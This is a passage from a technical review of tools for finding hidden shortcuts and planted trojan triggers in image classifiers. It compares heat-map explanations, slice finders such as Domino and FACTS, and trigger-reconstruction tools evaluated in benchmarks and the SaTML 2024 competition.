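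If the hand X-ray networks behaved the same way, a score of 0.37 would be no evidence of a shortcut, since two sound networks might differ just as much. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different images and networks and processed their heat maps differently, but they show why a low cause-for-concern score can't be taken as a warning. On hands, the cause-for-concern score for gradients is lower for the blur (0.28) than for the tag (0.37). If a low score were a warning, a user would be more likely to be alerted to an unknown blur than to an unknown tag, which is hard to believe of a method that barely detects the blur when it is present.

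Other methods may be less noisy. In the experiment by Ye and Farnia, Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, scored 0.872 across the two networks. But much of that score comes from the blocky shape of its maps, and the 500 most important pixels in each map had an overlap of only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps from ten versions of the same network, trained to predict how authentic people find an image. Woerl and colleagues found considerable noise in LIME, so its stability may depend on the task and settings. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor LIME. With a stable method, a difference between the maps of a suspect network and a normal one would be less likely to be noise.

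But the engineer has no normal network. Another network trained on the same data would also learn to use the tag. Woerl and colleagues show that averaging the maps of tens of networks removes most of the random variation, but if every network learned from tagged images, the averaged map would still reflect the shortcut. Training a normal network requires data in which the tag doesn't predict the answer, and anyone who prepared such data on purpose would already know about the tag.

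The engineer can therefore only look at the suspect network's maps and judge whether they seem odd. This might occasionally work, because a network can treat a missing tag as evidence against pre-puberty, and a heat map might then highlight the empty corner where the tag would have been. SSIM compares whole images, so it can't distinguish a revealing difference like this from scattered noise. However, the tag identifies only one of the five age groups. The network still has to use the bones to separate the other four, so many of its maps for untagged X-rays may look sensible.

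The cause-for-concern measure also assumes an extreme case in which the user doesn't know the cue and never sees an image that contains it. An engineer with the bone-age training data would see a tag on every pre-puberty X-ray. A heat map could then draw attention to the tag even if the engineer had not suspected it, but a sound network's heat map might do the same, given that the normal network scored 0.56 against the ideal map.

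### Training a classifier to read the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied later the same year that some post hoc explanations may be effective for unknown cues. They first objected that the measures need a different similarity function for heat maps, concept scores and training-example rankings, so the results have different units and can't show which kind of explanation works best. They also objected that the scores have no clear level that means "no information".

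To show this, they made up explanations for a network that tells hearts from ovals and uses a stripe as a shortcut. In the ideal version, the shortcut network's heat map highlights the stripe, or the place where it would be for the class that goes with it, and the normal network's map highlights the shape. This version had a cause-for-concern score of 0.991. Heat maps of pure noise scored 0.996, and also scored 0.965 for known-cue detection, which looks excellent.

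These numbers also look odd next to Adebayo and colleagues' finding that two images of random noise have an SSIM below 0.00023. The two teams may have scaled their images differently, which would matter because the SSIM formula contains constants that push the score towards 1 when pixel values are small compared with the assumed range. Either way, an SSIM score means little without a baseline from the same experiment.

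Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the similarity score with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They then tested the classifier on new images and on the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

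The idea comes from information theory. For a perfectly trained classifier, the average loss ℓ, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{shortcut}},E_{\text{normal}})$$

where the *E* terms are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. *D*<sub>JS</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The loss therefore shows how much an explanation reveals about the network, in the same unit for every kind of explanation. In practice, the classifiers were seldom good enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

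The tests covered integrated gradients, a training-example method and a concept method on two sets of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of 3D objects. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. Over all test images, the scores ranged from 0.569 to 1.00. The table gives the scores for the hardest images, which don't contain the cue and don't belong to the class associated with it.

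| Images and cue | Heat maps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.590 | 0.860 | 0.578 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.689 | 0.829 | 0.596 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.610 | 0.707 | 0.652 |
| 3D objects, square | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| 3D objects, stripe | 0.997 | 0.844 | 0.636 |
| 3D objects, noise | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.566 |

Every score is above 0.5, and for heat maps of the 3D objects the classifier was almost always right. It classified each network from a single explanation, so combining its predictions over many images might improve accuracy, as long as it didn't make the same mistake on every image from a given network. These results are evidence against any claim that explanations of cue-free images contain no trace of the shortcut.

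It is less clear what the classifier detected. On these images, the ideal heat map scored only 0.492, because an ideal explanation highlights the shape whether or not the network has a shortcut. The real heat maps of 3D objects scored up to 1.00, so the classifier must have used something other than a highlighted cue. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use, and suggest that a shortcut may change how a network extracts features even for unrelated classes. The classifier could also have detected another side effect of training the two groups of networks differently.

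The method doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the cue is not really unknown. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers knew, and the test networks relied on the same cue and performed the same task. To build such a classifier for the bone-age network, the engineer would have to suspect the hospital tag and then train dozens of networks with and without it. An engineer who already suspects the tag can instead paste it onto some untagged X-rays and calculate the spurious score, which needs only the network under review.

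The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues ask whether an explanation would alert a user, while Cardozo and colleagues measure whether it contains information that a specially trained classifier can extract. A fairer test of unknown cues would train the classifier on networks with many different shortcuts, then test it on a kind of shortcut absent from its training. It would also report misses and false alarms separately, since an accuracy of 0.7 could come from missing many shortcuts or from flagging many networks that have none.

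## How many planted failure groups slice finders recover

A slice finder searches a model's mistakes on labelled data for groups of similar examples, such as the bone-age network's pre-puberty hands without tags. Its user doesn't have to suspect a particular cue or pick out an image that contains it. On realistic images, though, the tools often recover less than half of a group that researchers have planted. They also need examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and the data in an ordinary audit may contain none.

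A slice finder gives each example an embedding, a list of numbers that can come from the model under audit or from another network, and looks for clusters of similar examples with many mistakes. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, embeds ordinary photos with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. It then fits 25 clusters, each with its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions, and returns the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most.

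To fit the clusters, Domino maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *S<sub>j</sub>* is a cluster, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of example *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its true label and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's prediction. The user sets γ. A high value favours clusters full of the same kind of mistake, which may have nothing visible in common. A low value favours clusters of lookalikes, on which the model may do perfectly well.

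### The Domino benchmark

To compare Domino with earlier tools, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels showing which examples belong to the planted slice. Of these, 984 use ordinary photos, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. In 202 cases, the slice is a rare subclass that makes up 1% to 10% of its class. In another 327, it is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

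The other 706 cases come closest to planted shortcuts. The researchers sampled the data so that the label had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8 with another attribute. The slice consists of the examples in which the two disagree. For example, if most collapsed lungs in the data appear with a chest drain, the slice contains collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. A case counted only if the trained model was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. This is a looser check than pasting in a tag and seeing whether the model's answer changes, because a model can do badly on a group for reasons other than relying on a shortcut.

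The benchmark also has 1,603 cases with simulated models, which are unlikely to have any failure slice except the planted one. For photos, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it. Tools often scored higher on these cases than on trained models, partly because a trained model's accuracy probably drops less on the planted slice.

The main score is precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices across the 1,235 cases, and no earlier tool identified more than 23%.

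A tool's score in each case is that of its best-matching slice, which helps tools that return many slices. Suppose the planted slice makes up 10% of a dataset and a tool returns random groups of ten examples. A single group would score 0.1 on average, but the best of 36 groups would score about 0.34. Precision-at-10 also ignores slices that match nothing, so it does not measure false alarms.

For shortcuts, the most revealing comparison is with a baseline that does no clustering and just sorts examples into the cells of a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones. For a detector of collapsed lungs, the table has four cells, two for correct answers and two for mistakes. This baseline beat Domino's clustering on correlation slices in ordinary photos and also did well on those in the X-rays and brain recordings.

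This makes sense if the model relies heavily on the cue. Most of the healthy patients wrongly diagnosed by a model that detects drains will have drains, so any ten of them will mostly belong to the planted slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. But the baseline can get a perfect score just by returning a group of misclassified patients, and somebody still has to notice the drains. Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how well people do that.

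Domino suggests a name for each slice. For correlation slices in photos, its top-ranked phrase, out of thousands, was the right name or a synonym in 41% of cases.

With trained models and ordinary photos, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 percentage points higher overall than the model's own activations, but the gap was much smaller on correlation slices. This is probably because a model that uses a cue has to represent it, so its activations separate examples with the cue from those without it.

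### Counting misses and false alarms with SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to measure what Domino's benchmark leaves out. In SpotCheck, a network must detect whether a picture of simple shapes contains a square. The pictures vary in six to eight features, such as the presence of a circle, the colour of the text, or noise in the background. Each network has one to three failure slices, called "blindspots", each defined by a combination of values for five to seven of these features. Because the networks are almost always right outside their blindspots, any other slice a tool reports is a false alarm.

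A reported slice belongs to a blindspot if enough of its images come from that blindspot. Plumb and colleagues then pool all the slices that belong to the same blindspot and measure how much of it they cover:

$$\text{recall}(S)=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{k:\ |\hat S_k\cap S|/|\hat S_k|\,\ge\,\lambda_p}\hat S_k\right)\cap S\right|}{|S|}$$

Here *S* is the blindspot, the *Ŝ<sub>k</sub>* are the reported slices, and λ<sub>p</sub> is the threshold for a slice to belong to the blindspot. The tool has found the blindspot if the recall reaches a second threshold. The recall pools slices because a user who receives "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported slices that belong to no blindspot.

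Suppose a blindspot contains 100 images, and a tool returns three slices of 50 images each. The slices contain 45, 20 and 40 of the blindspot's images, so their precisions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. If the precision and recall thresholds are both 0.8, the first and third slices belong to the blindspot. They share none of its images, so together they cover 85 of the 100. That is a recall of 0.85, so the tool has found the blindspot. The second slice is a false alarm, so one slice in three is false.

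The false discovery rate covers only the slices the tool returns up to the point where it achieves its discovery rate. If the tool in the example then returned seven more slices, all worthless, the rate would still be one in three, even though eight of its ten slices would be wrong. The rate also leaves out every network for which the tool found no blindspot. A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the user has few worthless slices to look through.

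Plumb and colleagues tested four tools on 100 networks and let each tool return up to ten slices. One of the tools, Spotlight, searches for dense regions of the embedding where the model's loss (a measure of its error) is high. Another, Barlow, uses a decision tree. A third, PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, reduces the network's activations to two dimensions and then clusters them.

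They then repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of photos with labelled objects. The networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the blindspots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Both thresholds were only 0.5 here, so up to half of a slice could be unrelated images.

| Slice finder | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, COCO photos |
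|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Every tool did far worse on photos, despite the looser thresholds. Even the best missed about half of the blindspots, and Spotlight's score fell from 0.79 to 0.14. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the synthetic scores as estimates for realistic images. Domino overtook Spotlight on photos, partly because Domino relies on CLIP, which was trained on photos and is probably less suited to coloured shapes.

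The COCO figures are less certain than the synthetic ones. The researchers kept only 65 of 90 planned test cases because the networks in the others didn't learn all the intended blindspots. Networks trained on photos probably also have unplanted faults, so there is no false discovery rate for COCO. In both experiments, the researchers planted the blindspots by mislabelling training images, so natural blindspots may not be equally easy to find.

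### What makes a planted group hard to find

On synthetic images, all four tools found a smaller share of the blindspots and returned more false slices when a network had more blindspots. Discovery rates generally fell on COCO too. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier tests, including the Domino benchmark, mostly planted one fault per model, so they may overstate the tools' performance. An ordinary network could easily have several shortcuts.

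Slice finders miss blindspots partly because they merge several into one slice. Of the images in blindspots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in slices that mixed several blindspots, compared with 33% to 39% for the other tools. The researchers looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten networks where merging was worst. In eight of them, they could easily see that the blindspots were separate, so the clustering had merged groups that the embedding kept apart. A merged slice could be worse for an auditor than an impure one, because its images really are mistakes but have no single explanation.

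More specific blindspots were harder for all four tools to find on COCO, and for all but Spotlight on the synthetic images. For example, "elephants with people" is a smaller group than "zebras", and the user needs to notice two things about it. All the tools had more trouble when a blindspot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the audited network's own activations, were less affected by the kind of feature that defined a blindspot than Domino and Barlow, which use other networks.

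The tools' settings had an even larger effect. On the 20 networks used for tuning, doubling Spotlight's minimum slice weight from 0.02 to 0.04 cut its discovery rate from 0.88 to 0.48. Domino's rate was 0.48 with γ at 5 and 0.72 with γ at 10. PlaneSpot's fell from 0.95 to 0.57 when it didn't use the network's confidence in its answers. Plumb and colleagues could choose the best values because they knew where the blindspots were, which an auditor doesn't know.

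There may be no single best minimum weight for Spotlight. Its average discovery rate was the same at 0.01 and 0.02, but the two settings did well on blindspots of different specificity. Finding both a broad shortcut and a narrow one in the same network might require both settings.

### Slice finders since Domino

Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, tried to find only the slices that a shortcut produces, which they call bias-conflicting slices. These are groups of examples in which the usual correlation does not hold. Their tool, also called FACTS, first trains a new network on the same data with a heavy penalty for complexity, which pushes the network towards the simplest rule available, often the shortcut. FACTS then clusters the examples in each class using this network's outputs and CLIP embeddings.

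FACTS and Domino scored the same on two standard datasets. Their precision-at-10 was 1.0 on Waterbirds, where the background predicts whether a bird is a water bird or a land bird, and 0.9 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which few men have blond hair. These datasets have only one or two bias-conflicting slices, so the researchers built a harder test from NICO++, a set of photos of objects in different surroundings. The test has six classes, each correlated with one context, such as birds with grass. Each class has five bias-conflicting slices, such as birds in water or in dim light. On this test, Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on the strength of the correlation, and FACTS scored between 0.56 and 0.62.

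FACTS fits up to 36 slices per class, so it has many chances at a good match. It scores lower on a stricter measure, which takes as many images from the best-matching slice as the planted slice contains and calculates the share that belong to the planted slice. At the strongest correlation, that share is 34% on average for FACTS and 15% for Domino.

FACTS could also report a real correlation that the audited model does not use as a shortcut, because it trains its own network to exaggerate whatever correlation the data contains. Ravuru and Srivastava found that text classifiers ignored some strong cues in their training data. Checking the audited model's own accuracy on each slice would help filter out such cases.

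Two years later, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, returned to the original benchmark. Their tool, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. It then gives every example a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where *l<sub>i</sub>* is the model's loss on example *i*, *q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if example *j* is among the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset. The result is a group of examples that the model gets badly wrong and that are close neighbours of one another.

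Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on dcbench, the public version of the Domino benchmark, which has 886 cases. The table gives the average precision-at-10.

| Slice finder | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD is clearly ahead, but on average fewer than half of its top ten examples for correlation slices belong to the planted slice. The 36.2% for Domino is also an average precision, so its closeness to the 36% of slices Domino identified in 2022 is a coincidence. The comparison leaves out the confusion-matrix baseline, which sorts the mistakes and had beaten Domino on correlation slices in ordinary photos, so it is unclear whether MCSD improves on that baseline.

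PlaneSpot ranks last here on every kind of slice, although it ranked first in SpotCheck. An auditor who chose a tool based on one benchmark could easily pick the worst tool for another kind of data.

Yu and colleagues also applied MCSD to a network trained to recognise blond hair in the full CelebA collection, without planting any failure groups. The network was right on 76.4% of blond people overall but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice. The images the researchers sampled from that slice all showed men, which fits the well-known correlation between blond hair and women. Among people without blond hair, MCSD picked out women in old-fashioned styles. Nobody had labelled this group, so the result can't be checked against a known answer.

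By the end of 2025, the older shortcut datasets had become so easy that they no longer separated the best tools. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four tools including Domino had perfect scores on Waterbirds, and two had perfect scores on CelebA. The paper's own tool, also called GH-ESD, scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on NICO++. The tool uses a language model to propose descriptions of possible failures and a second model to judge how well each image fits a description. It keeps a description if errors are more common among images that fit it better.

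Zhang and colleagues also wanted a test with real failures, so they collected the mistakes of four object detectors on more than 12,000 images. Three experts defined 21 failure slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks, and annotators identified the members of each slice. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which tags objects and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. An adapted version of FACTS scored 0.28.

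These failures are real, but the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions outside the 21 slices with correct answers. As with the simulated models in Domino's benchmark, this removes unlisted faults and makes the test cleaner than an actual audit.

HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant to a slice on the experts' list, so a user would have to discard more than 2,300 irrelevant ones. GH-ESD returned 102, of which 74% were relevant, and covered 90% of the list, compared with 71% for HiBug2. The relevance judgements may have favoured GH-ESD, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that made them, also proposes GH-ESD's descriptions.

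Most of GH-ESD's success comes from the language model's prior knowledge. Descriptions it proposed from the task alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for descriptions drawn from the images. Working from the task alone suits familiar difficulties, such as hidden bicycles, but is less likely to help with an oddity of one dataset, such as an unusual mark that a hospital adds to its images.

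### A higher score when the cue is on the list

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) outperformed Domino with CB-SLICE, a tool that works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict a list of human-readable properties, then predict the answer from those properties alone. A bird classifier of this kind might predict wing colour, size and background before it predicts the type of bird. CB-SLICE finds the properties that most affect the model's wrong answers, then clusters the misclassified examples by the model's predictions for those properties.

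The researchers tested it on four datasets. In MetaShift, cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, a network adds two handwritten digits, and the researchers coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red. The table gives precision-at-10. "Ordinary" means a standard network, and "bottleneck" means a concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together.

| Slice finder and model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
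|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, ordinary | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Domino, bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| CB-SLICE, bottleneck | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage over the other tools because in all four datasets the cue is one of the properties that the model learns to predict. These properties include the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. The tool isn't told which property is the cue, but somebody has already labelled it in every training image. This makes the cue much easier to find than a hospital tag that nobody has listed. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may do worse when the list of properties is incomplete.

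Precision-at-10 also measures only the top ten images in a slice, which may not represent the rest. On Waterbirds with the ordinary network, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the planted group, but only 5% of its whole slice did. For CB-SLICE with the bottleneck model, 76% of the whole slice belonged to the planted group. This comparison favours CB-SLICE because it clusters only mistakes, whereas Domino also clusters images that the model classifies correctly.

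Clustering only mistakes can also mislead a user about how often a model fails. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people. If a tool returns only the other 10%, the user may think the model always fails on such images. Konforti and colleagues' Waterbirds results contain a similar case. One of CB-SLICE's slices consists of misclassified land birds on water, but the model correctly classified about 80% of all land birds on water. To measure how often the model fails on a group, the auditor has to collect new images that fit the slice's description and test the model on them.

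Domino's score on Waterbirds fell from 1.0 in Yenamandra and colleagues' test to 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues', probably in part because of the validation data. In the official validation set, the background doesn't predict the bird, so a network that relies on the background makes many mistakes. Konforti and colleagues thought using that set would reveal information about the planted slices, so they took their validation images from the training set, where about 95% of the images with a given background show the expected kind of bird. That left far fewer mistakes to cluster. The two studies also used different networks and chose the number of clusters differently, so the data may not account for the whole drop.

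### When the shortcut causes no mistakes

If birds on the wrong background become rarer still, a slice finder eventually has no failures to find. Suppose an engineer tests the bone-age network on X-rays from the same source as its training data, where every pre-puberty X-ray has a tag and no other X-ray does. A network that recognises this age group by the tag alone will classify the whole group correctly. The shortcut causes no mistakes, so the data contains no failure slice for even a better embedding or clustering method to find.

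A slice finder needs an X-ray that the network misclassifies because of the tag, whereas a heat map can highlight the tag on a correctly classified X-ray. However, Adebayo and colleagues showed that a heat map may also highlight the tag when the network ignores it.

A few such X-rays may not be enough. If five of 1,000 pre-puberty X-rays have no tag and the network gets all five wrong, its accuracy on all 1,000 can still be 99.5%. Even a perfect slice finder could score at most 0.5 on precision-at-10, because only five images belong to the failure group. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Spotlight, they required each slice to contain at least 2% of the validation data. With these 1,000 X-rays, a slice would need at least 20 images, and at least 15 of them would have tags.

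If a cue correlated perfectly with the label, there would be no planted slice to find, so the benchmarks avoid such cases by design. In Domino's correlation cases, the correlation is never stronger than 0.8. If the cue and the label each occur in half of the images, they disagree in 10% of the images at a correlation of 0.8 and in 40% at 0.2.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also report that slices were particularly hard to find when the planted effect was weak, probably because the model then relies less on the cue and makes fewer extra mistakes. The published recovery rates therefore come from a middle range of correlation strengths, where the model learns the cue but there are enough exceptions to reveal the errors it causes. They don't measure how often a slice finder would detect a shortcut whose cue is almost always right.

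Slice finders need images that break the correlation among data the network has not seen, because a large network can memorise such exceptions in its training data. On the NICO++ training images with the strongest correlation, Yenamandra and colleagues found that an ordinary network's accuracy differed by only 0.001 between images that followed the correlation and images that broke it, compared with 0.23 for their deliberately simplified network. Yu and colleagues likewise explain that slice finders need separate validation data because deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly.

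Zhang and colleagues accept that the evaluation data limits what any slice finder can discover. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and advise users to also run standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data. But if that data represents only the hospital that supplied the training images, its images will have the same tags in the same places as the training images.

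Data from another source is more likely to break the correlation. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector scored much lower at a third hospital, which revealed a problem without any slice finder. A slice finder could then help show which patients the detector gets wrong. However, an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't be sure that the new data breaks the correlation, because another hospital may tag its X-rays in the same way.

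## Tools that must draw or name the shortcut themselves

A tool that draws the cue from scratch doesn't need an image that contains the cue, as heat maps do, or mistakes that the cue causes, as slice finders do. A tool that names the cue in words usually needs examples that contain it, but it gives the user a specific claim to check. Such tools have recovered planted everyday objects and common sounds fairly often, and visual styles almost never. But these results come from very few planted cues, and the testers often gave the tools or their users substantial hints.

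### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a convolutional network that sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry. Four were styles, such as wood grain or jellybeans, which the researchers applied to a whole photo with a style-transfer program. The other four were everyday objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For these, the researchers relabeled unedited training photos that already contained the object, so that a photo with a fork in it became a "cicada".

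Half of the patches and styles were meant to work on only one class of photo. A green star, for example, made the model label wallets as orangutans. On validation images, the patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects only 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on photos that contained a patch, measuring how well each heat map correlated with the patch's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, which traces outlines in the photo without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat this baseline. Five other methods, including LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. These are poor results for a test in which the cue was known and present in every image.

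### Drawing the trigger

The researchers gave the feature synthesis tools the class that each trojan made the model predict. An auditor without that information would have to run the tool for all 1,000 classes and decide which results looked suspicious.

Feature visualisation adjusts an image until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, such as the output neuron for "cicada". An adversarial patch is a small square whose pixels the tool adjusts until photos containing it receive the target label. RFLA-Perturb makes them by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator, which tends to produce patches that look like objects. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches. TABOR comes from security research and was designed to reconstruct small triggers.

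SNAFUE makes synthetic patches, then searches a large collection of real pictures for ones that produce similar activations in the network. It pastes the 300 closest matches into photos and keeps the ten that best produce the target label.

To score the tools, the researchers showed people ten images for each trojan and asked which of eight options the images resembled. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine tools at once. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the main tools' share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each kind.

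| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

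The two versions of feature visualisation differ only in how they encode the picture while adjusting it, but one was useful and the other did no better than guessing. All the tools combined had the best average, two points above RFLA-Perturb, but that difference is not statistically significant.

Object trojans were the weakest and the easiest to find. The elephant-skin style trojan worked on every validation image, but only 4% of people identified it from the combined images. Slice finders, by contrast, had more trouble when the planted effect was weak. A likely reason for the difference is that the three best tools draw or select patches that look like objects, whereas a style covers the whole photo and has no shape. Scores for different kinds of trojan are not strictly comparable, because the answer options were words for object trojans and pictures for patch and style trojans.

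### What multiple choice can hide

TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 47% of people picked the strawberry patch from them and 45% picked the jellybean style. With 100 people per tool, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain these results. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled the right option more than the other seven. They could have measured this by showing people images made from a network without the trojans, but the survey had no such control.

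Some scores were far below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Only 1% of people shown RFLA-Gen's images for the fork trojan chose the fork, although the same tool scored 96% on the apple and 100% on the sandwich. Images like these are worse for an auditor than no images, because they lead people to the wrong object. An auditor also couldn't tell from the tool's average that this might happen on the next trojan.

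The researchers tried replacing the people with CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. CLIP's average confidence in the right option was 6% for RFLA-Perturb, the tool that helped people most. That is about half what guessing would give, and a benchmark scored by CLIP would have ranked the tool last.

An auditor of a real network has no list of eight options to choose from. SNAFUE has a similar limitation because it can only return pictures from its collection. Even when the researchers added the true patches to that collection, SNAFUE returned the right patch among its top ten pictures in only two of four cases. This may be because it discards any picture that the network associates with the target class. The filter is meant to remove ordinary pictures of that class, but it could also remove a trigger.

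### Four secret triggers

The researchers then opened the benchmark to outside teams, as Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One challenge was to beat the 49% score on the original 12 trojans, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. But the 2023 paper had already listed all 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust a tool until its images resembled them, much as Delzer and Bender adjusted SpRAy.

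The other challenge was closer to an unknown-cue test. The network contained four more trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret, and entrants had to name them without a list of options. The rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed any method but only one guess per trojan. Entrants knew that each trigger was an object found naturally in photos. They apparently also knew the target classes, because the organisers' table marks only the triggers as revealed afterwards.

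The table shows the guesses, with each trojan's success rate on validation images next to its trigger.

| Entry | Spoon (24%) | Carrot (32%) | Chair (18%) | Potted plant (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
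| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, counting "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". Four of the five entries identified the chair, even though that trojan worked less than a fifth of the time.

SNAFUE had scored 77% on objects in the multiple-choice survey, but the entrant who used it here named only one of four. The trojans and the people were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a list of options can help a lot. Two of the wrong guesses were "barrel" for the carrot trojan, whose target class was "drum", and "boxing gloves" for the potted plant trojan, whose target class was "punching bag". The network may really associate those objects with those classes, in which case SNAFUE could have found true associations and still missed the planted ones.

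The two entries that named all four triggers both compared the network with a clean one. TextCAVs starts with a list of words that a language model identified as related to the ImageNet classes. CLIP converts each word into an embedding, and a trained linear layer converts that into a direction in the network's activations. As in TCAV, the tool then measures how sensitive a class such as "lawn mower" is to the direction for "spoon". It repeats the measurement on a standard ImageNet network and returns the words for which sensitivity differs most between the two networks.

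Unlike TCAV, TextCAVs needs no example images. But the right word has to be on its word list, and a list of words related to the classes is unlikely to include one hospital's initials. Entrants in this competition could also use an ordinary ImageNet network as a clean comparison, because the organisers had planted the trojans by fine-tuning. The engineer with the bone-age network has no clean network to compare against.

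The remaining teams disagreed about how realistic the pictures should be. FEUD redraws its trigger with a diffusion model, and Casper and colleagues judged its pictures the most realistic in the competition. Prototype Generation makes few assumptions about what a picture should look like, because a more natural picture may not reflect what the network has learned. But its images were harder to read, and strong ordinary features of the target class tended to obscure the trojan.

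None of the secret triggers was a style, and styles were hard to find in the main challenge. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to reconstruct a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one in the images.

### Naming a sound

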